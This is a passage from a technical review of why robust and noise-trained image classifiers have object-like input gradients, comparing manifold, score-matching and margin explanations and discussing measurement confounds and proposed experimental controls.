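| Smaller norm | The off-manifold part of the gradient shrinks | The smoothed log density is flatter | For a given logit difference, a greater distance requires a shorter gradient |
| Better synthesis | Steps along the gradient stay closer to real images | Steps along the gradient lead to more probable images | Changing the class takes a large, visible change |

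The margin account gives one of the weaker reasons, because it predicts a focus on the object only if the images on either side of the boundary have similar backgrounds. If the gradient matches the image itself, as in the version by Etmann and colleagues, it should match the background too.

The smaller gradient norm is well documented. Lunk and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training reduced the sum of the gradient's absolute entries in both a CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet network, even at perturbation radii small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. But robust training penalises steep responses directly, so a shorter gradient barely tests any of the accounts. In the three-input example, the gradient of the log odds shrinks from a length of 1,000 to 1.6.

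Synthesis looks like a more demanding test, and researchers have used each account to explain it or something close to it. Peng and colleagues use the manifold account to propose that an attacker can more easily reconstruct training images from a network whose loss gradients lie close to the manifold's tangent space. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that following a logit gradient uphill searches for the peaks of the implicit density, and that adding noise at each step would make this a standard sampling method. *Your Classifier Can Do More* found that adversarial images had almost the same energies as clean ones under robust classifiers, which suggests that small steps along a robust gradient stay in regions where the implicit density is high.

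*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* gives another reason to use robust classifiers for image generation. It argues that their gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on those gradients. This is plausible for loss gradients but doesn't hold for logit gradients, since adding the same function to every logit can change their gradients without changing the loss or the attack.

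The three-input example reproduces both the success and the limits of synthesis. A step of length 1 from halfway between the classes, along the gradient towards class +, ends 1.38 from the class mean for the standard classifier and 0.19 from it for the noise-trained classifier. But the noise-trained classifier's endpoint is 19 standard deviations away from the sheet of real data in the thin direction. Similarly, a synthesised image can have the visible features of its class and still be easy to distinguish from real images by its statistics, an outcome that all three accounts allow.

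### A correct score can imply tangency, but not the reverse

The accounts aren't logically independent. In an appendix, Bordt and colleagues prove that a correct class score lies in the tangent space if the data concentrate uniformly near the manifold. Suppose the images of each class fill a thin band around the manifold, and the density at any point in the band depends only on the nearest point on the manifold. A small step at right angles to the manifold doesn't change the nearest point, so the log density stays the same and the score has no off-manifold part. If a network's logit gradients equal the class scores, as in the strong score account, they must then have a tangent fraction of 1.

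Uniform concentration is a strong assumption. If the density falls off smoothly with distance from the manifold, the score is still tangent to the manifold for images exactly on it. For other images, the score also has a part that points off the manifold. This part cancels only when one class's score is subtracted from another's, and only if the density falls off in the same way for every class.

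In the three-input example, each class has its own sheet. At a point on the sheet of class +, the score of class + is tangent to the sheet, but the score of class − has an entry of −1,000 for the thin input, pointing towards the other sheet. The difference between the two scores is correct for the clean data, but its tangent fraction is only 0.002. The weak score account therefore doesn't imply a tangent gradient when the classes differ in an off-manifold direction.

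When data are uniformly concentrated, a gradient with a low tangent fraction can't equal the class score, but one with a high tangent fraction can still be wrong, because many tangent vectors have nothing to do with the score. In the example, a classifier that used only the distractor would have the gradient (0, 1, 0) and the maximum tangent fraction of 1. Yet its gradient would be at right angles to the score difference, its mean signed distance to the boundary would be zero, and it would be right half the time.

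## Can noise-trained and adversarially trained models separate the accounts?

In the linear Gaussian example, noise training and ℓ2 adversarial training produce the same set of gradient directions, so comparing them can't favour any account. Deep networks might behave differently. Noise training is also the one robust training method for which a simple formula gives the gradient that perfect training would reach. But published comparisons mix up several gradients:

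- the gradient of a noise-trained network at a clean image
- the gradient of the same network at a noisy image
- the gradient of a smoothed network, which is an average over many noisy copies of an image
- the gradient of an adversarially trained network, usually at a clean image

In a linear network, the first three are the same, but in a deep network, all four can differ.

### The optimum of noise training

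Suppose a network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible noise-training loss, and has unlimited data. Its log-probability gradient then follows in four steps:

1. For a given noisy input x, the loss averages −log p_θ(y|x) over the labels of all the clean images that could have produced x. This average is lowest when p_θ(y|x) equals p_σ(y|x), the true probability of label y given the noisy input.
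2. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p_σ(y|x) is the class score minus the overall score of the noisy images.
3. The denoising identity turns these two scores into (E[x₀|x, y] − x)/σ² and (E[x₀|x] − x)/σ², where x₀ is the clean image.
4. Subtracting one from the other cancels x.

The result is

∇log p_σ(y|x) = (E[x₀|x, y] − E[x₀|x]) / σ².

The gradient is the difference between two denoised images, one made by a denoiser that is given the class and one made without it. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (Thiry and Guth, 2024) derives the same formula and points out that the gradient consists of the details a denoiser can recover only when it is given the class.

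For example, suppose a pixel is either 0 or 1, and is 1 in 80% of cat pictures and 20% of dog pictures. Suppose also that the classes are equally common and σ = 0.25. If the noisy value is 0.5, the expected clean value is 0.5 without the label and 0.8 with the label "cat", so the gradient is 0.3/0.0625 = 4.8. If the noisy value is 1, the clean value was almost certainly 1 for either class, and the gradient is only 0.004. The optimal gradient is large where the noise leaves the clean value uncertain and the class label helps predict it.

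This is the most precise prediction of the weak score account. It specifies the gradient's value at every pixel, and two good denoisers are enough to compute the right-hand side without a classifier.

The optimal gradient need not look like an object at every noise level. When σ is very large, the input carries almost no information, so the formula gives a faint blur, which is the average picture of the class minus the average of all pictures, divided by σ². When σ is small, the two denoised pictures are nearly identical. For a CIFAR-10 picture with noise of about 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, Thiry and Guth had to magnify the difference 500 times to make it visible.

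### A low loss with the wrong gradient

A network can come close to the optimal probabilities and still have poor gradients. Suppose its log-probability is correct except for a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x₁), where x₁ is the value of one pixel. The ripple changes the log-probability by at most 0.001, so it barely affects the loss, but it changes the gradient by up to 1.

Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, found a mismatch of this kind in a problem simple enough that the true gradients could be computed. The data were two interleaved crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. They trained a classifier on noisy points with the cross-entropy loss. As the loss fell, the average error of the log-probability gradient rose. This average weights the whole region evenly, including places where training points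 seldom fall, so it may overstate the error at typical inputs.

Their remedy was to add a second loss term,

½‖∇log p_θ(y|x) + ∇log p_σ(x) − (x₀ − x)/σ²‖².

The first two gradients should add up to the class score, and given x and y, (x₀ − x)/σ² equals the class score on average. The extra term reduced the average error from about 0.19 to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, when the classifier steered a diffusion model that had no class information of its own, the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 4.10 to 2.25. The gradients from noise training with cross-entropy alone could evidently be improved.

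If a noise-trained network's gradient doesn't match the formula, the weak score account may be wrong about what makes gradients object-like, or the training may not have come close enough to its optimum. A test can distinguish these only by directly measuring how well the gradient matches the formula.

### Why clean images are a problem

The formula holds at any input x, but a network learns to follow it only where the training inputs lie. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28, and nearly all noisy copies of an image are between 26.5 and 29 away from it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, two unrelated images are only about 20 apart.

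Training at this noise level therefore almost never includes an input that resembles a clean image. The network's gradient at clean images is an extrapolation, and the theory of the optimum gives little reason to trust it.

Training over a range of noise levels, including very low ones, seems to solve the problem, but the network can then behave like an ordinary classifier on clean images, because it has been trained like one at almost no noise. It can treat these images differently because the noise level of a large image is easy to recognise, and many such networks also receive it as an extra input. The formula also becomes unstable at very low noise, as Thiry and Guth note. At σ = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the difference between the denoised pictures becomes an error of 10 in the gradient. The score account's prediction is best tested on noisy inputs, with σ large enough for the class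 to visibly change the denoised picture.

### What averaging adds

Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with noise of σ = 0.5. They changed a picture in 300 steps to raise the logit of a chosen class, keeping it within an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the original. Each step followed the average of the logit gradients at 20 noisy copies of the current picture. The resulting pictures had recognisable features of the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, but they often lacked overall coherence. A synthesised solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. With an ordinary network and no averaging, the pictures only became grainier.

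They also varied σ. With σ = 1, the procedure tended to produce a single instance of the class, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the picture. The formula for the optimum suggests that this happens because light noise hides only fine detail, so knowing the class changes the denoised picture locally. Heavy noise also hides the layout, so the class influences where whole objects go. The margin account can also explain this trend, because a smoothed network with a larger σ is more robust and should require larger changes.

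An appendix compares several other choices, all judged by eye:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Raising the average logit or lowering the cross-entropy loss | The logit gave pictures closer to the class |
| 1, 5, 20, 25, 50 or 75 noisy copies | Little difference above 20, slightly less developed pictures with 1 |
| Base network trained with noise or by adversarial training of the smoothed classifier | No large difference |

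The last comparison is hard for the margin account to explain. Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier gives much higher certified accuracy, meaning that more predictions are correct and guaranteed not to change within a given distance of the input. If distance to the boundary made the pictures object-like, this training should have made them more object-like. But a visual comparison could easily miss a moderate improvement.

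None of these results isolates the effect of noise training, because Kaur and colleagues always combined it with averaging at test time. Averaging helps on its own, as SmoothGrad showed for standard networks. For example, if the logit contains a ripple sin(kx₁), averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple by exp(−k²σ²/2), which is about four millionths for k = 10 and σ = 0.5. Test-time averaging therefore removes the kind of error that cross-entropy training can leave in the gradient.

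The comparison with a single noisy copy doesn't remove the confound either. If each of the 300 steps uses fresh noise, the steps together still average over 300 noisy copies. Varying σ also leaves the confound in place, because a larger σ meant both noisier training and wider averaging.

Averaging also provides a guaranteed margin. If the smoothed classifier gives its top class the probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, its prediction can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

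(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this distance is 0.64. The guarantee applies to averaged probabilities, while Kaur and colleagues mostly followed the gradients of averaged logits. Even so, their smoothed networks were trained on noise, averaged over noise and far from their boundaries, so all three accounts predict the pictures they saw.

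### Noise training on its own

The CIFAR-10 experiments by Srinivas and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of noise training, since their description of the input gradients doesn't mention averaging over noisy copies. At the intermediate noise levels where the gradients were most similar to the estimated score, they also looked like the objects in the pictures.

If these gradients came from plain networks at clean images, neither adversarial training nor averaging is necessary for object-like gradients. But the comparison doesn't test the formula for the optimum. Srinivas and colleagues used logit gradients, which the noise-training loss only partly determines, and compared them with a score rather than a difference between scores. They also varied the strength of each method separately, without matching the methods on distance to the decision boundary.

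That distance matters because a network trained on noise but used without it tends to have little adversarial robustness. Thiry and Guth write that noise at test time is critical, citing a 2017 analysis by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. In their own experiments, a network trained to classify and denoise noisy CIFAR-10 images withstood attacks better than an ordinary ResNet-18, but not as well as JEM, which isn't very robust itself.

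A linear classifier shows why resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to attacks. Random noise of standard deviation σ typically shifts its output only as much as a worst-case change of length σ. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has length about 28, but withstanding it is comparable to withstanding an attack of length 0.5. A deep network can be even more vulnerable to attacks, because a small pocket of wrong predictions near a clean image barely affects its accuracy under noise. Averaging the network's predictions over noise gives the right answer despite such a pocket, but without averaging, an attack can succeed by moving the image into it.

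If a noise-trained network has object-like gradients at clean images while its boundary is about as close as a standard network's, a large margin could not be the general reason why robust networks have such gradients. The inequality of Etmann and colleagues would still hold, since it allows alignment at a small margin. The results of Srinivas and colleagues are tentative evidence for this outcome, but establishing it would require measuring the distance to the boundary and the quality of the gradient in the same networks.

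### Classifiers that guide diffusion models

Classifier guidance provides evidence about noisy inputs. At each step of a diffusion model, the gradient of a classifier's log-probability can push the image towards a chosen class. The classifier has to work at every noise level, so people train it on noisy images and give it the noise level as an input. The formula for the optimum applies in this setting, and guidance normally uses the gradient without averaging.

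*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) compares two ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture. Dhariwal and Nichol had released the first, which was trained on noisy images. Kawar and colleagues trained the second on noisy images that they also attacked, changing each by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance to raise the loss and stopping as soon as the classifier was wrong. At several noise levels, the adversarially trained classifier's gradients marked the object better and contained less static. When the researchers used each classifier to change clean images towards other classes, within a distance of 100, the noise-trained classifier mostly added static, while the adversarially trained one added features of the class.

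The result at clean images seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result of Srinivas and colleagues, but only the guidance classifier receives the noise level as an input. It can therefore respond like an ordinary network when that input indicates no noise, which a network trained at one fixed noise level can't do.

The noisy inputs are more informative. The images had 128 by 128 pixels, so when image and noise have equal weight, the noise has a length of about 157, far larger than an attack of length 0.5. If the noise-trained classifier had been close to its optimum, its gradient would already have been the correct difference of scores, and training on attacks would have moved it away from that difference. Since the attacks made the gradients more object-like, either noise training ended far from its optimum or the correct difference of scores is less object-like than a gradient shaped by attacks.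 The first possibility fits the findings of Chao and colleagues. The second would contradict the score-matching account as an explanation of object-like gradients.

Kawar and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the same function can be added to every logit without changing the loss. Adding it doesn't change the log-probability gradient used for guidance either, so it can't explain their result. Ripples that change the probabilities only slightly are a more likely cause. Kawar and colleagues also cite Kaur and colleagues as evidence that noise training alone makes gradients more interpretable, but the pictures in that work came from averaged gradients.

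Guidance from the adversarially trained classifier also produced slightly better images than guidance from the noise-trained one. The Fréchet Inception Distance was 2.85, compared with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier and 5.91 without guidance. In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the adversarially trained classifier's images 40.4% of the time and the noise-trained classifier's images 32.4% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about whether the gradients were correct, because the diffusion model already received the class label and in theory needed no guidance. A classifier that improved the images must have been compensating for the diffusion model's errors or sharpening its output.

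Placing a denoiser in front of a classifier can also make its gradients more object-like. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2023), in *DiffAug*, gave a guidance classifier both the noisy image and a denoised version of it. Without adversarial training, its gradients at noisy inputs were more structured than those of a classifier that received only the noisy image. The average Fréchet distance of the generated images also fell, from 2.81 to 2.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.44 to 5.24 on ImageNet.

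Sastry and colleagues trace the structure to the denoiser. The gradient with respect to the noisy image has to pass back through it, which multiplies the gradient by the matrix

J = Cov[x₀|x] / σ²,

where Cov[x₀|x] describes how the clean images that could have produced x differ from one another. (The formula is for noise added without rescaling the image.) For data that follow a bell curve with variance v in some direction, J multiplies the gradient in that direction by v/(v + σ²). With σ = 0.5, the factor is 0.8 for a variance of 1 and 0.0004 for a variance of 0.0001. The denoiser thus suppresses off-manifold directions and keeps those in which images vary, whatever the classifier has learned.

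This supports the manifold account's claim that people see gradients along the manifold as object-like. It isn't evidence about how robust training works, because the denoiser filters the gradients. The filter also keeps distractors, and one with a variance of 4 would keep 94% of its gradient.

### A crossed design

An experiment would have to vary training, averaging and input to separate their effects. The design below is a proposal, and the table gives what each account most plausibly predicts. A "noisy" input has noise at the training level σ, and averaging uses the same σ.

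| Training | Averaged? | Input | Manifold account | Weak score account | Margin account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Clean or noisy | Static | Poor match to the score difference | Static, since the boundary is close |
| Standard | Yes | Clean or noisy | Less static, if it differs between copies | Poor match | Better only if the boundary moves away |
| Noise | No | Clean | Object-like, if the insensitivity carries over | No firm prediction | Mostly static |
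| Noise | No | Noisy | Object-like | Equals the difference of denoised pictures, divided by σ² | Mostly static, if the boundary is close |
| Noise | Yes | Clean | Object-like | Equals the average of these differences over the copies | Object-like |
| Noise | Yes | Noisy | Object-like, if the insensitivity carries over | No firm prediction, since the total noise exceeds σ | Depends on the distance |
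| Adversarial | No | Clean | Object-like | Better match than standard training | Object-like |
| Adversarial | No | Noisy | Object-like, if the insensitivity carries over | No firm prediction | Depends on the distance |
| Adversarial | Yes | Clean or noisy | As without averaging, or better | No firm prediction | Depends on the distance |

The best-known results come from noise-trained networks with averaging and from adversarially trained networks at clean images. The accounts make the same predictions for both. Their predictions differ most for noise-trained networks without averaging. If such a network had object-like gradients at clean images close to its decision boundary, that would be evidence against the margin account. The weak score account's exact prediction applies at noisy images, where a researcher could check it with a conditional and an unconditional diffusion model.

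Noise-trained and adversarially trained networks should be matched on accuracy, adversarial distance and gradient norm one at a time, because matching on all three at once may be impossible. If the networks are equally accurate on the kind of input used to compute the gradients, a difference in their gradients can't be explained by one being the better classifier. Matching on adversarial distance tests the margin account directly, because the account predicts that networks with equal distances have equally object-like gradients. For smoothed networks, this distance has to be measured by attacking the averaged classifier. Matching on gradient norm controls for the shorter gradients that robust training produces.

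A further comparison would add a network trained on noise and attacks together, like the one by Kawar and colleagues. If it matches the difference of denoised pictures less well than a network trained only on noise, but people still find its gradients more object-like, then a better match to the score can't be what makes gradients look like objects. If it matches the difference better and people also find its gradients more object-like, attacks probably remove errors that noise training leaves behind, and the weak score account remains possible.

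Three recent papers fill in parts of the table. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, 2024) reports that guidance gradients from standard networks are often unstable on noisy inputs, and that stabilisation techniques improve the generated images considerably. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) addresses the same problem without training a special classifier. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) includes networks trained with Gaussian noise in its tests against adversarial attacks, a robustness measurement that the gradient studies lack.

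The closest result to the comparison by Kawar and colleagues is an ablation in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, which removes adversarial training from a classifier that works at every stage of image generation. Without that training, following the classifier's gradient for more steps no longer improved the images consistently. But the classifier separates two kinds of generation path rather than classes of objects, so the ablation tests how stable the gradients are, not whether they look like objects.

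## Which measurement choices can create or hide a difference?

Even when two networks match in accuracy and in distance to the decision boundary, the length of the gradient, the units of the pixels and the choice of reference picture can each create or hide a difference between their gradients. Worked examples below without a named source are original calculations.

### Gradient length

Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 changes no prediction. Each logit gradient keeps its direction and becomes ten times shorter, so a statistic based on logit gradients doesn't measure direction if this division changes it. The tangent fraction and the cosine with a reference stay the same. The gradient norm changes, and so do the unnormalised boundary gaps that Wang and colleagues measured. Hyvärinen's score-matching objective also changes, because its trace term shrinks by a factor of 10 and its squared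 gradient norm by a factor of 100. Since robust training shortens gradients, these statistics are biased towards the account they are supposed to test. A smaller gap looks like support for the margin account, and a lower objective can look like a better estimate of the score.

The check doesn't work for log-probability gradients when there are more than two classes, because dividing the logits also changes the probabilities that weight the classes. If the logits are very small, the gradient compares the predicted class with the average of all the others. If they are very large, it compares the predicted class almost entirely with the class that has the second-highest logit. Two networks that differ only in confidence can therefore have log-probability gradients that point in different directions.

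High confidence also shortens the gradient of the loss, an effect called saturation. In the two-pixel example, that gradient was (−0.46, 0.23). Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the probability of "cat" to 0.999994 and shrinks the loss gradient to about (−0.00012, 0.00006), which is about 3,800 times shorter, even though the logits are ten times steeper.

Saturation can shrink the loss gradient and so make a network look more robust than it is. This probably happened in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which summed the absolute entries of the loss gradient at each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The average was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. But at the pictures where each network withstood a ten-step attack, the average was only 0.03 for the standard network (about 25 pictures)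 and 11.8 for the adversarially trained one. Judged by gradient norm alone, the standard network would seem far more robust at those pictures. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced its accuracy to zero, so its loss gradients were most likely too small for the weaker attack to follow. Gradients of a logit, or of the difference between two logits, avoid the problem.

Gradient length also affects robustness itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a recent type of vision network, on unaltered pictures only, with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, it kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and zero for standard training. The penalty doesn't seem to have merely hidden the gradients from the attacks. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and attacks built on the adversarially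 trained network fooled the penalised network less often than attacks built on the penalised network itself.

Measurements at clean images alone would have hidden a difference between the two robust networks. At those images, their loss gradients had the same average Euclidean length (0.31, compared with 28.7 for the standard network), and the loss was about equally curved. Along the direction of an attack, however, the gradient grew faster in the penalised network.

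### Scaling for display

Published pictures of gradients usually don't show their length. Etmann and colleagues, for example, stretched each gradient separately to fill the range from black to white. A saturated gradient thousands of times shorter than its neighbour then appears with the same contrast. Stretching also gives extreme values a lot of influence. If one entry is 50 and all the others lie between −1 and 1, the others fall within 4% of the grey scale and the map looks blank.

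Clipping the extreme values helps, but the result depends on how many are clipped. Bordt and colleagues report clipping the largest 0.005% of values in their main figure, but the default in their published code is 0.5%. The code pools three maps of 1,024 values each, so 0.005% would clip essentially no values and 0.5% would clip about 15. Neither setting affects their tangent fractions. But when the evidence is a picture, every network needs the same display rule, chosen before anyone looks at the maps.

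### Pixel scale and attack radius

Most image classifiers begin by normalising the picture. In each colour channel c, they subtract a constant m_c and divide by a constant s_c, so the first layer receives z_c = (x_c − m_c)/s_c. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂x_c = (1/s_c) ∂f/∂z_c.

For ImageNet, s_c is about 0.225 in every channel, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is about 4.4 times as long as the gradient with respect to the normalised input. The attack radius is larger by the same factor in normalised values, so a radius of 4/255 (0.016) in pixel values becomes 0.070. This is why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues multiply their penalty by the radius divided by 0.225. Comparing radii or gradient norms across papers requires converting them to the same units first.

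If the channels or pixels are scaled by different constants, the direction of the gradient changes too. This can change the tangent fraction, because scaling a pixel multiplies that component of the tangent vector by the constant but divides that component of the gradient by it. For example, if the manifold runs along (1, 1) and the classifier's gradient is (1, 1), the tangent fraction is 1. Doubling the scale of the second pixel, so that z₂ = 2x₂, makes the manifold run along (1, 2) and changes the gradient to (1, 0.5). The tangent fraction falls to 0.8, even though the classifier and the data are the same.

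Changing the pixel units changes a score and a classifier gradient in the same way, so if the two are equal in one set of units, they are equal in all of them. The measure for the manifold account, however, can depend on the units. The effect is tiny with the usual ImageNet constants, but it could be large if somebody standardises every pixel separately, because pixels near the edge of an MNIST digit hardly vary. The simplest control is to compute all gradients, tangent spaces and scores in the original pixel values.

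### Centring

Subtracting a constant from every pixel affects the margin account most. For a linear classifier with no bias term, gradient g = (1, 0.2) and picture x = (0.6, 0.4), the alignment |⟨x, g⟩|/‖g‖ is 0.68/1.02 ≈ 0.67, which equals the picture's distance to the boundary. Subtracting 0.5 from each pixel changes the picture to (0.1, −0.1) and reduces the alignment to 0.08/1.02 ≈ 0.08.

If the classifier adds a bias of 0.6 to make up for the shift, it makes the same predictions as before. Its boundary is still 0.67 away, and its gradient is still (1, 0.2). Only the split between the alignment and the bias term has changed. Switching to the cosine doesn't solve the problem, since the cosine falls from 0.92 to 0.55.

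Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, showed the same thing with a real network. They took an MNIST classifier for pixel values from 0 to 1 and adjusted its first-layer biases so that it gave the same outputs when the pixel values were shifted to between −1 and 0. The two versions had identical gradient maps but different maps of gradient times input. Using a patterned shift instead of a constant one, they could make a checkerboard appear in a digit's gradient-times-input map. The CIFAR-10 part of the user study by Bordt and colleagues compared plain gradients with gradients multiplied by the image, so its result may depend on how the pixels were coded.

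Etmann and colleagues warn that their alignment measure depends on colour space, shifts and normalisation. This also matters for the explanation, because the claim that a large margin forces the gradient to resemble the image has to specify whether zero in that image means black or the average colour. A researcher could report the alignment under both codings, together with the bias term. An increase that appears under only one coding is weak evidence that the margin shapes the gradient.

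### Resizing

Bordt and colleagues enlarged their MNIST32 digits from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolation. The number of pixels rose from 1,024 to 65,536 while the manifold still had ten dimensions, so the chance level fell from 0.10 to 0.012. The tangent fraction also fell for the plain gradient and every other explanation method they tried. They suggest that alignment is harder when the manifold takes up a smaller share of the space. That may be right, but they also switched from a small convolutional network to a ResNet-18, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Tangent fractions from images of different sizes can't be compared without their chance levels.

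Shrinking a gradient map works like a blur and can make a standard network's gradient look more like a robust one's. When a map shrinks from 224 by 224 to 64 by 64 pixels, each new pixel averages about 12 old ones. This makes noise that is independent between pixels about 3.5 times weaker but preserves smooth patterns.

### What the score reference shows

To measure how object-like a gradient is, Srinivas and colleagues compared it with an estimate of the score:

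1. They gave an image x to the denoiser of a diffusion model, set to noise level σ, and obtained a denoised image D(x, σ).
2. They took (D(x, σ) − x)/σ² as the score.
3. They compared this map with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which passes both maps through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and measures how much its internal activations differ. They reported 1 − LPIPS, so higher values mean greater similarity.

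They fixed σ, for example at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, before any LPIPS comparison, so they could not have tuned it to the result. But they picked the values that gave the best-looking scores, so some of the measured similarity may be similarity to a good-looking picture. For ImageNet, they also had to reduce the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the size their diffusion model was built for.

The description mentions no added noise, so x is apparently a clean image. The estimate is then a denoised version of a clean image minus the image itself, which is mostly the detail that the denoiser mistakes for noise. Suppose images follow a bell curve and vary with variance v along some pattern. A perfect denoiser keeps a share v/(v + σ²) of the pattern, so the typical strength of that pattern in the estimate is

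√v / (v + σ²).

The strength of a pattern with variance v is largest when v = σ². With σ = 0.5, the strength is 0.10 for a variance of 100, 1 for a variance of 0.25, and 0.04 for a variance of 0.0001. In photographs, broad areas of light and dark vary most and fine patterns least. The estimate therefore suppresses both extremes and keeps a band of medium detail that depends on σ and would consist largely of edges and textures.

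If the image contained noise at this level, the finest patterns would have a strength of 2 instead of 0.04, and the score would look mostly like static. The reference looks like an object partly because it is evaluated on a kind of image that rarely appears in the density model's training data. This makes the score-matching account look stronger than it is, since any gradient with edges in the right places will resemble the reference.

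LPIPS's developers designed it to predict how similar two photographs look to people, so using it on gradient maps adds some uncertainty. It also doesn't measure direction. A gradient and its negative have a cosine of −1, but their edges are in the same places, so LPIPS may rate them as fairly similar. Reporting a cosine or correlation alongside LPIPS would show whether the two vectors point the same way. Srinivas and colleagues describe the score as a stand-in for the Bayes-optimal gradient, which they could not compute.

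### Errors in the tangent space

Tests of the manifold account also need a chance level for comparison. The chance level of the tangent fraction is √(128/3072), or about 0.20, for the 128-dimensional tangent spaces that Srinivas and colleagues estimated on CIFAR-10.

That figure is for random static and may be far too low for a smooth vector. Autoencoders with short codes tend to produce blurry images, so their output tends to vary in smooth directions. In the extreme case, the estimated tangent space would consist of the 128 smoothest patterns an image can contain. A random vector made from the 192 smoothest patterns would then have a tangent fraction of about √(128/192), or 0.82, despite having no connection to any classifier. Robust gradients are smoother than standard ones, so this error would make the manifold account look better supported than it is.

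Errors in the estimated directions can also lower the fraction. If half of the 128 directions were wrong and lay outside the true tangent space, a gradient spread evenly over the true space would score at most 0.71 instead of 1.

To test stability, Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole MNIST32 procedure ten times with newly trained autoencoders, and the ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same in all but one repetition. This is reassuring for digits, but each repetition also generated a new dataset, whose tangent spaces were exact by construction. For photographs, a better test would be to train several autoencoders with different code lengths on the same pictures and check whether the difference between standard and robust gradients persists.

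### Edges as a rival explanation

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely gradients follow edges. At each pixel, they took the largest absolute value of the logit gradient across the three colour channels and compared it with edge strength, computed with a fixed filter. The correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength was −0.45 for the standard Swin Transformer and +0.56 for both the gradient-penalised and the adversarially trained versions. The standard network was most sensitive in flat regions, while the robust networks were most sensitive near edges. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the correlation, because multiplying the gradient by a constant only shifts its logarithm.

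An edge filter uses no information about classes, data density or decision boundaries. If robust gradients match its output this closely, they will also resemble any reference that contains the image's edges, whether it is a score, a tangent vector or the image itself.

In a further experiment, they trained a network to point its logit gradient towards the edge map, using a training term that didn't depend on the gradient's length. The network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. However, matching a smooth target could still shorten or smooth the gradient indirectly, so the result doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of length.

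In one failed variant, the network was trained to match the absolute values of its gradient to the edges. Training succeeded, but the network did not become robust. The sign of the trained network's gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, which the absolute values conceal. A saliency map that shows only absolute values can therefore look object-like even when the gradient itself is noisy.

### Proposed controls

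Scores on the three measures mean little without a simple substitute's score for comparison. Each control proposed below replaces the robust gradient with something simpler and repeats the same measurement.

| Substitute | What it contains | What follows if it scores as well as the robust gradient |
|---|---|---|
| An edge map of the image | Outlines, but nothing from a classifier | The measure mainly rewards edges |
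| The standard network's gradient after blurring | The standard network's own evidence without the fine static | Robust training may only remove static |
| Random vectors with the robust gradient's frequency spectrum | The same smoothness, but no outlines | The measure mainly rewards smoothness |

An edge map has no sign, so a better substitute for measuring cosine similarity is a blurred copy of the image minus the original, which is the change a very crude denoiser would make. To make the random vectors, one can split the robust gradient into sine waves, keep the strength of each wave and shift it by a random amount.

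Blurring can evidently remove much of the noise in a standard gradient without any robust training, so the blurred gradient is a serious competitor to the robust one. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) removed the high frequencies from the gradients of ordinary ImageNet networks, with a cut-off tuned to each network. The filtered gradients were consistently better at identifying the pixels that the prediction depended on, and they predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the full gradients.

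### Differences between the networks

Some of the static in the gradient comes from the architecture. Muzellec and colleagues traced it to two operations that shrink the image inside the network: max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, and striding, which skips positions. Max-pooling left a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so the static can't all be sensitivity learned from the data. Comparing a standard network that uses max-pooling with a robust one that doesn't would therefore overstate the evidence for whichever explanation the robust network was meant to support.

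The choice of activation function can also create or hide a difference. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute noisy gradients to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that these transitions can also make a training method fail. When they replaced the ReLU units of a ResNet-50 with GeLU units, which are smooth, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.8% to 30.0% with the gradient penalty, but only from 31.6% to 32.6% with adversarial training. The gap between the two methods was therefore 24.8 percentage points with ReLU and 2.6 with GeLU. Etmann and colleagues used ReLU networks, while Srinivas and Fleuret used smooth softplus units, so their results for gradient penalties are not directly comparable.

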